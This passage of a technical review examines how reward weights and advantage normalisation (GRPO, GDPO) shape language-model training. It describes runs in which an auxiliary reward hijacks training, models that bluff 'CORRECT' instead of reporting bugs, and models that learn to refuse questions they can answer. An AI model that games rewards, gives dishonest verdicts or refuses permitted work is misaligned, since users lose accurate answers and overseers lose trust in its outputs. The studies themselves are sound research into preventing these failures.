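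The fine-tuned Llama runs still give some evidence that emphasising a quality can lower it. A third equal-weight run, without the penalty, closely resembles the other two. The three equal-weight runs produced 99, 101 and 102 valid outputs, and the three emphasised runs produced 38, 82 and 82. Each emphasised quality was also lower than in all three equal-weight runs. If the weights made no difference, the emphasised runs would have the three lowest counts of valid outputs one time in 20. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, especially because the grouping was chosen after the results were known. The pattern disappears without supervised fine-tuning, with counts of 39, 76 and 88 for equal weights and 26, 83 and 93 for emphasis.

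Unequal weights probably made training less reliable for this Llama model after supervised fine-tuning, and in one run the score for the emphasised quality collapsed. The experiment is not good evidence that putting more weight on a quality tends to lower it. It also compares only two weights, a third and three fifths, and Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that training might not fail with a smaller imbalance.

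### Rewards for diversity

Diversity is worth checking for another reversal because developers often add it to a quality reward and can easily weight it too heavily. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests this by training Qwen3-8B to write six responses to each prompt, each under a different role number. The diversity reward for a response is its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five. In one set of runs, the researchers added this reward to a quality score, with a weight of 1, 10 or 100 on diversity.

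The table gives two measures of diversity on open-ended prompts: the average distance between responses, and an estimate of how many of ten responses are really distinct. Quality is accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and other abilities, measured both with and without the role numbers in the prompt.

| Reward | Average distance | Distinct responses out of ten | Accuracy with roles | Accuracy without roles |
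|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.131 | 1.82 | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| Diversity weight 1 | 0.204 | 2.33 | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Diversity weight 10 | 0.976 | 9.64 | 5.7% | 64.5% |
| Diversity weight 100 | 0.970 | 8.75 | 5.4% | 61.6% |
| Diversity only | 0.993 | 9.77 | 10.7% | 61.1% |

The results show a severe trade-off between diversity and accuracy with roles. As the diversity weight increased from 1 to 10, diversity rose almost to its maximum and accuracy collapsed. Between 10 and 100, both measures of diversity fell slightly. Diversity had probably reached its ceiling by a weight of 10, and the small dip is probably variation between runs rather than a reversal. The run with no quality reward, which is the limiting case of raising the diversity weight, had the highest diversity. Also, neither measure is exactly the quantity that training rewarded.

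Accuracy responds non-monotonically to the diversity weight. It was higher with a weight of 1 than with quality alone, but with roles it then fell to about 5% as the weight increased further. A little diversity may have helped the model find better answers during training, though the paper does not test that explanation.

The main method in *Forty Shades of Blue* also gives diversity a weight of 100, but rewards it only in responses that pass a quality threshold. With this restriction, accuracy with roles was 71.6% and the average distance was a modest 0.257. The same weight therefore had a very different effect when poor responses could not receive the diversity reward.

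Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, found the same thing in mathematics. When every answer could receive a diversity bonus, the model wrote increasingly long answers, which raised its bonus, and accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not prevent the loss of accuracy. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. In the failed runs, accuracy fell but the rewarded diversity did not, so this is not a reversal either.

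*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder trade-off in image generation. A very small diversity weight preserved too little variety, and an overly large one slowed progress on the main reward, a score predicting which images people prefer.

Raising the diversity weight can change which policies are optimal, although both of these papers include a theorem that it cannot. In both, the derived bonus for a finished output is essentially that output's diversity, which is an ordinary reward term. The trade-off that Liu and colleagues observed is therefore expected from the proof in the previous section.

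The effective weight on diversity can also be smaller than the weight that was set, because a response's diversity depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that GRPO keeps a third of the weight on a pairwise diversity bonus with groups of four responses, and none of it with groups of two.

### Cases in which the emphasised part rose

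Other multi-part rewards behave more as developers expect. In *RefineSVG*, code became shorter as the weight on brevity rose, even though the weights sum to one, as in the process-model experiment. Coupled weights therefore don't have to produce a reversal. In an extreme case from *Multi-GRPO*, an image generator was rewarded only for the accuracy of text inside the image. Text accuracy improved, but PickScore, the automated rating of the whole image, quickly got worse.

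*Multi-GRPO* also compares its standard version, which divides the combined advantage by three (the number of rewards), with one that omits this division. Omitting it triples all the weights at once, and all three scores rose: from 0.952 to 0.984 for colour, from 0.938 to 0.955 for text and from 0.897 to 0.915 for PickScore. The balance between the rewards had not changed, so the gains presumably came from larger updates. Raising one weight alone also enlarges the update to some extent, unless the algorithm rescales the total. Some of the improvement in the emphasised score may therefore come from faster training rather than from the new priorities.

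Emphasising a quality can also help only temporarily. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies GRPO with a main reward and an auxiliary one that can take over training. Giving the main reward more relative weight changed when the takeover began, but not the final result. The extra weight would therefore look effective only in a short run.

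## How does advantage normalisation change what a weight does?

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel a weight completely, or limit its effect to selecting between two fixed updates. Raising a weight under GRPO may therefore produce no response, or a sudden one, even when nothing else has gone wrong.

### How the division cancels a weight

Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard maths problem. All four are wrong, but the first has the right format. The reward is accuracy plus w times format, so the totals are w, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25w and their standard deviation is 0.433w. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Because w cancels out, the update is the same at a weight of 0.01 as at 10.

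The same thing happens in every group where only one term varies. If a model abstains in all but one of its outputs, the division also makes the penalty for a wrong answer the same size as the reward for a right one, whatever penalty the developer chose.

Now take a group of two outputs that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two terms.

| Weights on the two terms | Differences from the average | Advantages after the division |
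|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | +0.49, −0.49 | +1, −1 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | +0.01, −0.01 | +1, −1 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | −0.01, +0.01 | −1, +1 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | −0.49, +0.49 | −1, +1 |

The update is a step function of the first weight, so lowering the weight from 0.99 to 0.51 changes nothing, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the whole update.

In larger groups, advantages can change more gradually with the weights. Suppose four outputs score (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the first weight stays at 1. Lowering the second weight from 1 to 0.1 raises the advantage of the (1, 0) output from 0 to 0.90.

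One formula covers all these cases. Write the reward as f + w·g, as before, and let A be the advantage of each of the G outputs in a group. Then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,g_i=\mathrm{sd}(g)\cdot\mathrm{corr}(g,\;f+w\,g)$$

The left side measures how strongly the update favours outputs that score well on g. If f is constant, the correlation is 1 at any positive weight, so the weight cancels. With two outputs and no tie, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, which produces the step.

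The correlation also never falls as w rises, because its slope has the same sign as Var(f)·Var(g) − Cov(f, g)², which cannot be negative. Within a single update, the division can therefore produce plateaus and jumps but not a reversal. This is true even when the weights sum to one, because only their ratio matters after the division, so coupled weights are a less likely explanation for the falls in the process-model experiment. The result may not hold over a whole run, because each update changes the outputs that the model samples next.

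### Normalising each term separately

*GDPO* starts from a related loss of information. When two outputs are scored on two equally weighted pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 0.71 where the table above has 1.) So if one output fails both checks, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one check or both.

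The paper's method divides each term by its own standard deviation within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up. Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

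Separate normalisation restores the weight's effect in both earlier examples. For the outputs scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give advantages of ±0.02 before the last step, and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give ±0.98. For the four wrong answers, the advantages are now proportional to w. The last step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so w still determines how much format counts relative to accuracy on other prompts.

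However, separate normalisation does not always restore a lost difference. In the paper's example, three outputs score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no update. With equal weights, separate normalisation gives no update either, because the two normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, although the paper states that it would give one. A proof in *Multi-Reward Hacking* covers this case.

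In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that GRPO gives any two captions with equal total rewards the same advantage when each is compared with the same other outputs, and they report better captions when each reward is normalised separately. But a weighted sum is meant to treat outputs with equal totals as equally good, so separate normalisation optimises something other than the written objective. The effective weight on a raw score becomes w divided by that score's standard deviation, which varies between prompts and during training.

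The method did help in practice. *GDPO* trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8%, against 30.2% for ordinary GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs had the right format, against 76.3%.

The researchers also tried removing the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, but no output had the right format. They attribute this to instability. The reward ranges may also explain it, since the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all outputs to a prompt are equally correct, the division enlarges the differences in format to a standard deviation of 1. Without it, the format reward may have been too weak to learn from. If so, cancelling a weight can sometimes help by strengthening a term that the developer has weighted too lightly.

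### A sweep in which priorities barely moved

*GDPO* also includes a weight sweep. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, hoping to give correctness priority. The table shows the percentage of responses over the limit on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. The last two columns come from runs in which only correct answers could earn the length reward.

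| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| 1.00 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |

Before training, 85.6% of responses were over the limit. With the ordinary length reward, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share over the limit. Average accuracy on five benchmarks also barely changed, going from 68.3% to 68.7% with GRPO and from 68.8% to 68.6% with GDPO. So separate normalisation did not give the developers the control they wanted.

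The paper concludes that weights are unreliable when one objective is much easier than the other. Saturation is probably a large part of the reason. With equal weights, a smaller model from the same family reached a full score on length within about 100 of its 500 training steps. Once all outputs for a prompt are within the limit, the length term no longer varies, so its weight has no effect.

The share of over-long responses rose slightly with both methods between weights of 0.5 and 0.75, but the increases are too small to be evidence of a reversal. AIME has 30 problems and the researchers sampled 16 responses to each, so the increases amount to one extra response out of 480 for GRPO and three for GDPO.

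Rewarding brevity only in correct answers made the weight effective again. With GRPO, over-long responses fell steadily as the weight rose. With GDPO, they hardly changed up to a weight of 0.75 and then dropped sharply. The paper gives only one figure per weight and no spread between runs, so the shape of this last curve is uncertain. At a weight of 1, the restriction raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. It also produced many more over-long responses, because wrong answers were no longer rewarded for brevity.

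### When an auxiliary reward takes over

Cancellation does more damage when an auxiliary reward is easy to earn without doing the task. *Multi-Reward Hacking* trains Qwen3 models on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The main reward is 1 for a correct answer. In one setting, the auxiliary reward is 1 for any negative final answer. This reward is deliberately flawed, because the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems.

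The researchers varied the auxiliary reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 and gave the main reward the remainder. With Qwen3-1.7B, every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and 2 to 3% correct answers, compared with 31% correct for a model trained on correctness alone. Smaller auxiliary weights only delayed this outcome.

The reason is the same as in the example of the four wrong answers. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and one is negative. The negative answer gets an advantage of 2.65, whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. As the model gives more negative answers, it gets fewer problems right, so more of its groups contain no correct answer and normalisation cancels the weight more often.

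Scoring the final models on the rewards they were trained for shows that the takeover has two causes. With equal weights, the collapsed model scores about 0.51 and the model trained on correctness alone scores about 0.17, so a perfect optimiser would also prefer negative answers. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the collapsed model scores about 0.12 and the other about 0.28, so the developer's reward favoured correct answers but training failed to produce them.

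A simplified model in the same paper makes the role of the division clearer. The policy can pursue the auxiliary reward, which always succeeds, or attempt the problem, which succeeds with some probability. Without the division, attempting the problem wins if the auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the main weight, is below that probability. With the division, the limit depends on how hard the problem is:

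- If attempts succeed 90% of the time, any auxiliary weight smaller than the main weight is safe, so the division makes training slightly more forgiving.
- If attempts succeed 30% of the time, the auxiliary weight must be below 0.21 of the main weight when the policy starts out mostly attempting the problem.
- If attempts succeed 30% of the time and the policy starts out favouring the auxiliary reward, no tested weight is safe, down to a thousandth of the main weight.

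Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so one weight may not be safe for all of them.

However, weights can change the endpoint. With the larger Qwen3-4B, an auxiliary weight of 0.1 kept negative answers at 4%, and the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts was 61.6%, compared with 63.4% after training on correctness alone and 4.1% with equal weights. When the auxiliary reward was instead given for answers under 200 tokens, a weight of 0.1 failed on both models, and the average answer shrank to 40 tokens on the smaller model and 9 on the larger. A weight that works for one model and reward may therefore not work for another model or reward.

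The researchers also tried MO-GRPO, which normalises each term separately but omits GDPO's last step, and a version of GRPO without the division. Both collapsed in all four combinations of model and auxiliary reward. But these runs used equal weights, at which even a perfect optimiser might get a higher total reward from the takeover, so they don't show whether a small auxiliary weight would have been safe under either method.

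Giving the auxiliary reward only for correct answers worked. *GDPO* uses the same rule for length, apart from a scale factor that GRPO's division removes. With the brevity reward, the smaller model's answers were 33% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and the larger model's were 44% shorter. The chance of a correct answer in four attempts fell only from 48.1% to 45.3% for the smaller model and from 63.4% to 58.1% for the larger. Correct but long answers must still receive some reward. When the researchers rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, both models collapsed to answers of about nine tokens.

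### Terms that have almost stopped varying

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, normalise each reward separately for a different reason. In their image-classification runs, the format reward may saturate early, and they argue that it then dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward. A reward that is exactly the same for all outputs has no effect on the advantages, so any harm must come from the small differences that remain.

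Separate normalisation can make these differences worse. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) gives an example with four outputs and two terms. Only the first output does well on a term that the model is still learning. On the other term, which the model has almost mastered, the first output scores 0.05 below average and the second 0.05 above. If the raw scores are added together, the first output has the higher total. Separate normalisation stretches the 0.05 to 1.41, almost as much as the 1.73 that the first output gets for doing well on the harder term. The second output then has the higher total, 0.84 against 0.32, because of a difference that may only be noise in the scoring.

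GRPO can produce a similar error, but only when the useful differences are also small in raw units. In another example from the same paper, the useful signal is a score of 0.04 on one output, and noise of 0.03 on the other term cancels it. A developer could fix that by raising the weight on the harder term. With separate normalisation, even a tiny difference on a nearly constant term gets that term's full weight.

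As a remedy, He et al. propose setting the weights for each batch in proportion to each term's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A nearly constant term then gets little weight, which largely undoes the damage that separate normalisation can cause.

The gains were mostly small. On tool calling, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 36.3% to 36.4% with GRPO and from 35.6% to 36.6% with GDPO. These figures are averages of four evaluations, which do not capture the variation between training runs. The larger model did slightly worse with plain GDPO than with plain GRPO, so separate normalisation does not always help. The method added less than 3% to the time per training step, while an alternative that compares the gradients of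 the terms added 159 to 189%.

In the tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and format improved later. Zhu and colleagues describe the opposite order, so developers can't assume that format is the term whose weight should be reduced.

Weighting by spread also changes what a weight sweep shows. He and colleagues let the developer multiply the automatic weights by fixed ones. But a larger fixed weight may make a term saturate sooner, which lowers its automatic weight and offsets part of the increase. The response curve would then look flatter than the term's influence early in training would suggest.

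Rare rewards could be a more serious problem. For a pass/fail reward, the coefficient of variation is about 10 when 1% of outputs pass, 1 when half pass and 0.1 when 99% pass. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers to 0.7% of the maths problems in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Weighting by spread would initially have given the flawed reward for negative answers about twelve times as much weight as a reward that half the outputs earned. Spread measures how much outputs differ on a term, and they can differ as much on a flawed reward as on a useful one.

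### Weights on individual tokens

The effect of a weight may also depend on which outputs the algorithm normalises together. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to call software tools for users who write in Spanish. The model often chose the right tool but filled in the details in English, so the researchers tripled the reward on the tokens containing these details. The table shows the percentage of calls with details in the right language and the percentage that were fully correct.

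| Algorithm | Token weight | Right language | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 74.0 | 55.3 |
| GRPO | 3 | 77.7 | 55.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 71.1 | 45.4 |
| PPO | 3 | 50.8 | 25.9 |

With PPO, the target quantity itself fell by 20 points. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this happened because PPO normalises advantages across a batch of different prompts, whereas GRPO compares outputs generated from the same prompt. They did not test this explanation by changing the normalisation alone.

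The reward values offer one possible explanation. A call with the right structure but details in the wrong language earns 1.0, and a perfect call earns 2.5. Tripling the reward on the wrong-language tokens raises it to 3.0, more than the 2.5 on the other tokens of a perfect call. If the algorithm compares all these tokens with one batch average, it can reinforce the error that the weight was meant to correct.

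The fall under PPO is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports 72.6% for language and 58.4% for fully correct calls with the unweighted PPO model, both still far above the results with triple weight. The gain under GRPO is less certain, because another comparison in the paper reports 81.2% for language with GRPO and the same reward design, higher than either GRPO figure in the table. The reversal also involves a token weight, which is closely related to an objective weight but multiplies the whole reward on certain tokens instead of a separate language term.

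## What happens when honesty, abstention or calibration is rewarded more strongly?

Rewarding a model more strongly for honesty or caution usually produces more of the rewarded behavior, but the model may extend that behavior to cases where it is wrong. In the experiments below, models called correct programs buggy, refused questions that they could answer, and gave worthless answers with suitably low confidence. The rewarded quantity rarely fell, but accuracy or the share of questions answered did.

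### Paying for evidence of a bug

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a Python function is correct. A model can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. This answer earns r if software confirms the counterexample and nothing otherwise. The model can also answer CORRECT, which always earns b because passing tests cannot prove that a function has no bugs. When the function is buggy, the model can therefore bluff with CORRECT and be sure of b, or make an honest attempt with BUGGY and earn r with probability p, the chance that its counterexample works.

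r is the objective weight on valid counterexamples, and b is the objective weight on CORRECT. The two are independent, so raising r does not lower b.

A threshold follows from the advantages in a single group. Suppose the model writes n outputs for one buggy program, and k of them are bluffs. The expected average reward is (k·b + (n − k)·pr)/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives

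$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b)$$

Training favours attempts if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1, whatever the mix of answers in the group. The first coding model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, had a success rate p of 0.735, and b was 0.3, so r had to exceed 0.41 for training to favour honest attempts.

These experiments did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that can distort weights, as the previous section explained. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would lower the threshold for one of their models to pr/b = 0.77, where r equals b, but they did not test this.

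### The pull of the correct programs

The threshold ignores the other half of the training set, the programs that really are correct. On these, CORRECT is the right answer and BUGGY earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards CORRECT. This push carries over to the buggy programs because the same network judges both. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs only if

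$$\tilde p\,r>(1+\kappa)\,b,\quad\text{where}\quad \kappa=\frac{s\,c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

W_t and W_o measure how undecided the model is about the buggy and the correct programs, respectively. Each program contributes h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY. The success rate p̃ is p with more weight on the programs the model is undecided about. The number c is the reward the model loses by calling a correct program buggy, which equals b in the coding task. The number s measures how strongly an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs.

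Before training, κ was 0.92 for the Qwen model and 0.98 for Phi-3.5-mini, the second coding model. A simple case explains why κ is close to 1. If a model could not tell buggy programs from correct ones, and half the programs were buggy, BUGGY would earn pr on half of them and nothing on the rest, while CORRECT would earn b on all of them. BUGGY would earn more on average only if pr/b were above 2.

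The pull fades during training because, once the model reliably answers CORRECT on the correct programs, all its outputs for each of those programs earn the same reward and produce no update. When pr/b is between 1 and 1 + κ, honest verdicts should therefore become less frequent at first and recover later. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then recovered to 39% by step 100. Phi's fell from 65% to 7% and reached 49% by step 200. At step 30, Qwen's detection was 0% at ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1.25, and a developer who stopped the runs there could not have known that only the last would recover.

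When the researchers trained the Qwen model on buggy programs alone, there was no dip, and detection was already 92% at step 10. But by step 30 the model was calling every correct program in the test set buggy.

### When the payment is too high

The carry-over also works in the other direction. A large r pushes the model towards BUGGY on buggy programs, and this affects its verdicts on correct ones. Above a certain ratio, the push outweighs the correct programs' own pull:

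$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}=1+\frac{W_o\,c}{s'\,W_t\,b}$$

Here, s′ measures the carry-over from buggy programs to correct ones. Based on measurements taken before training, this ceiling is at a pr/b of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both coding models.

To test the prediction, Bottman and Oblomkov trained each model once at a ratio of 2 and once at 3. The table gives the percentage of buggy programs called buggy, the percentage of correct programs called correct, and the average of the two, which is the overall accuracy because the test set has 337 programs of each kind. All runs ended at step 100 except Phi's run at a ratio of 1.25, which ended at step 200.

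| pr/b | Qwen: buggy | Qwen: correct | Qwen: overall | Phi: buggy | Phi: correct | Phi: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 73 | 65 | 74 | 69.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 3 | 100 | 51.5 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 68 | 49 | 94 | 71.5 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 | 76.5 | 66 | 78 | 72 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 | 69 | 87 | 52 | 69.5 |

Raising the ratio from 2 to 3 increased the detection of buggy programs to 93% for Qwen and 87% for Phi. Valid counterexamples, which earned r, also became more common. Multiplying the detection rate by the share of counterexamples that worked gives an increase from roughly 59% to 71% of buggy programs for Qwen and from 51% to 64% for Phi. The higher weight therefore increased the behavior it rewarded, with no reversal.

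Truthfulness over the whole test set fell. Qwen's overall accuracy dropped from 76.5% to 69%, below its level before training. Phi's dropped from 72% to 69.5%, which could be sampling error. The problem was worse earlier in training. At step 30 of its run at a ratio of 3, Qwen called all the buggy programs buggy but only 13% of the correct ones correct. The exact figures are uncertain because each model was run only once at each ratio, but false alarms rose sharply in both models, as the theory predicted.

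A perfect optimiser might also have raised some of these false alarms. If a model thinks a program is buggy with probability x, the expected reward is x·pr for BUGGY and b for CORRECT, so BUGGY has the higher expected reward whenever x is above b/(pr). At a ratio of 3, that cutoff is one third. At a ratio of 2, it is one half, which is also the cutoff that gives the most correct verdicts when both kinds of mistake count equally. Part of the loss at a ratio of 3 may therefore come from the rewards themselves, and better training would not remove it.

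### Runs close to the threshold

Most of the runs near pr/b = 1 use a logic task instead of code. The model receives some facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. If it says the goal follows but gives no valid proof, it earns b. It earns r for showing that the goal doesn't follow, which it does by listing everything that does follow, if a checker accepts the list. Honesty here is the percentage of underivable goals in a test set that the model calls underivable.

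Bottman and Oblomkov compared this checker with a lottery. For any claim that the goal doesn't follow, the lottery gives a reward of r with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so both rewards have the same expected value when training begins. The table shows each run's honesty at step 100 for a model that started at 99%.

| pr/b | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
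| 0.80 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 76, 35 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 82, 38, 62, 69 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.07 | 94, 96 | 87 |

The checker changes the outcome because it rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them. At a ratio of 0.95, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the current value of pr/b above 1. Honesty then recovered if the model had not already stopped making attempts. Under the lottery, better attempts earned no extra reward, and every run that started below the threshold collapsed.

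Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improvement and bluffing, and its outcome near the threshold depends on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, the two runs with the checker looked alike for the first 30 steps. One was 76% honest at step 100. The other had fallen to 7% by step 80 and was back at 35% when training ended, which the researchers class as undecided. In a harder version of the task, three runs at 0.92 ended at 20%, which counted as collapsed, and at 36% and 47%, which counted as undecided. A simulation fitted to runs at other ratios had given each of these three runs a 4 to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps.

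A sweep with one run per weight could easily produce a false reversal here. At step 100, the better run at 0.93 was 76% honest, and three of the four runs at 0.95 were below that. A developer who compared that run with one of those three would conclude that slightly increasing the weight on honesty had reduced it. By step 160, all four runs at 0.95 were between 68% and 85% honest.

Away from this narrow band, the threshold predicted outcomes well. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, although some runs on code were still recovering when they stopped. The collapsed models still had the information they needed. A simple classifier fitted to the logic model's internal activations before training could still tell derivable from underivable goals after honesty had collapsed. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 92 to 99% of the time.

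### Penalising wrong answers

A common way to discourage guessing is to give +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If a model has probability q of being right, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average. This is positive only when q is above λ/(1 + λ), so a larger penalty should make the model answer only when it is more confident. The cutoff is 50% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9.

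This reward has the same structure as the one for bugs, with "I don't know" as the option whose reward is certain. Bottman and Oblomkov varied λ on grade-school maths problems with a model that was right 70% of the time when it answered. By their threshold, abstaining earns more reward on average once λ exceeds 2.34. After training at λ values of about 0.6 and 1.9, the model abstained on 1 to 3% of test problems. At 2.9, it still answered 94%, because training had raised its accuracy enough for answering to earn more than abstaining. At 9.4, both runs abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem that the model had solved eight times out of eight before training.

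Refusing those easy problems can't be the best policy, since answers that are almost always right earn a positive reward even with a penalty of 9.4. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why training might get stuck there. Write the probability of answering a question as P = 1/(1 + e^−v), where training changes v and v₀ is its starting value. Let m be the average reward for answering, q − λ(1 − q), and β the weight on the KL penalty. The gradient that drives v is

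$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\,\big]$$

The first term in the bracket comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty, which should pull the model back towards its original rate of answering. But P(1 − P) multiplies both terms, so when the model answers one time in a thousand, it shrinks each to about a thousandth of its size. The KL penalty therefore pulls only weakly when the model has almost stopped answering, which is when a strong pull is needed to restore the original rate.

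The total KL penalty for refusing every question is also limited. If a model originally answered each question with probability 0.88, the KL divergence of complete refusal is only about 2.1. With β at 0.01, this reduces the reward by 0.02. If the two models swapped roles in the KL penalty, the penalty would grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero. Che and colleagues show that this would keep the answer rate from falling to nearly zero.

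Vanishing gradients alone don't explain why easy questions suffer. If every question had its own v, training would push it up on questions worth answering and down on the rest. Che and colleagues find that collapse requires three conditions together:

- Answering everything must lose reward on average, so the model's average accuracy has to be below λ/(1 + λ).
- Questions must share the part of the model that decides whether to answer, and the signal of confidence feeding that decision must be bounded.
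- The model must be able to choose abstention as an action during training.

Their simulation illustrates how these conditions combine. Half the questions have a 90% chance of a right answer and half have a 20% chance. With a λ of 1, answering an easy question earns 0.8 on average and answering a hard one loses 0.6, so answering everything still earns a positive average reward. With a λ of 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The losses on hard questions now outweigh the gains on easy ones in the shared decision, and the model stops answering both. When the model had a good signal of which questions were easy, the best policy would have answered 47% of all questions and earned an average reward of 0.199, but the trained policy answered none and earned 0.

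The reward curve doesn't show this failure. The average reward starts below zero and rises towards it as the model abstains more often, so a developer who watches only that curve will see steady improvement. The penalty eliminates errors, but it also eliminates all other answers, so coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, collapses.

### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with short trivia questions. They restricted the first token of every output to either answer or refuse, so they could read the probability of answering directly from the model. The training questions included a group that the model usually got wrong.

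In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, refusal spread quickly to questions the model could answer. On 500 test questions where the model had high accuracy, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so that signal caused the refusals. At the end of the collapsed run, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty on the decision to answer was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

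The 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10 and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65. Collapse therefore isn't always permanent, although there was only one such run and few developers would continue a collapsed run for that long.

The tests were narrow. The researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose reward, and both models come from the same family. They did not test refusals written freely in the middle of an answer. The proof covers simpler policies than an ordinary language model, so the evidence for real models comes only from the experiments. The maths sweep by Bottman and Oblomkov adds some support, because their model could write "I don't know" after working on the problem and still ended up refusing nearly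 everything at the largest penalty.

### When the penalty becomes one

Another problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight when a model abstains in all but one of its G outputs. The remaining answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is.

Once answers are this rare, the effective penalty is one, and the expected update raises the answer rate whenever q is above one half. With a λ of 4.5, the developer wants the model to abstain unless it is at least 82% sure, but the update also encourages it to answer when it is between 50% and 82% sure. On such a question, the intended penalty still has some influence when answers are common and pushes the answer rate down, while the effective penalty of one pushes the rate up when answers are rare. Che and colleagues show that the rate then settles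 at around one answer per group, so it depends more on the group size than on λ.

In this regime, a sweep of λ should show a plateau. The researchers confirmed that the update was the same at λ = 1, 4 and 9, but only when training a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen language model. Their runs on full models used an algorithm without the division, so those runs do not test this prediction.

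The effective penalty does no harm if the developer chose λ = 1 anyway. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from this version of the reward but object that it applies the same 50% cutoff to every question. They leave the rewards unchanged and, after normalisation, add a weight times 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. This encourages abstention on questions where most attempts fail and discourages it where most succeed.

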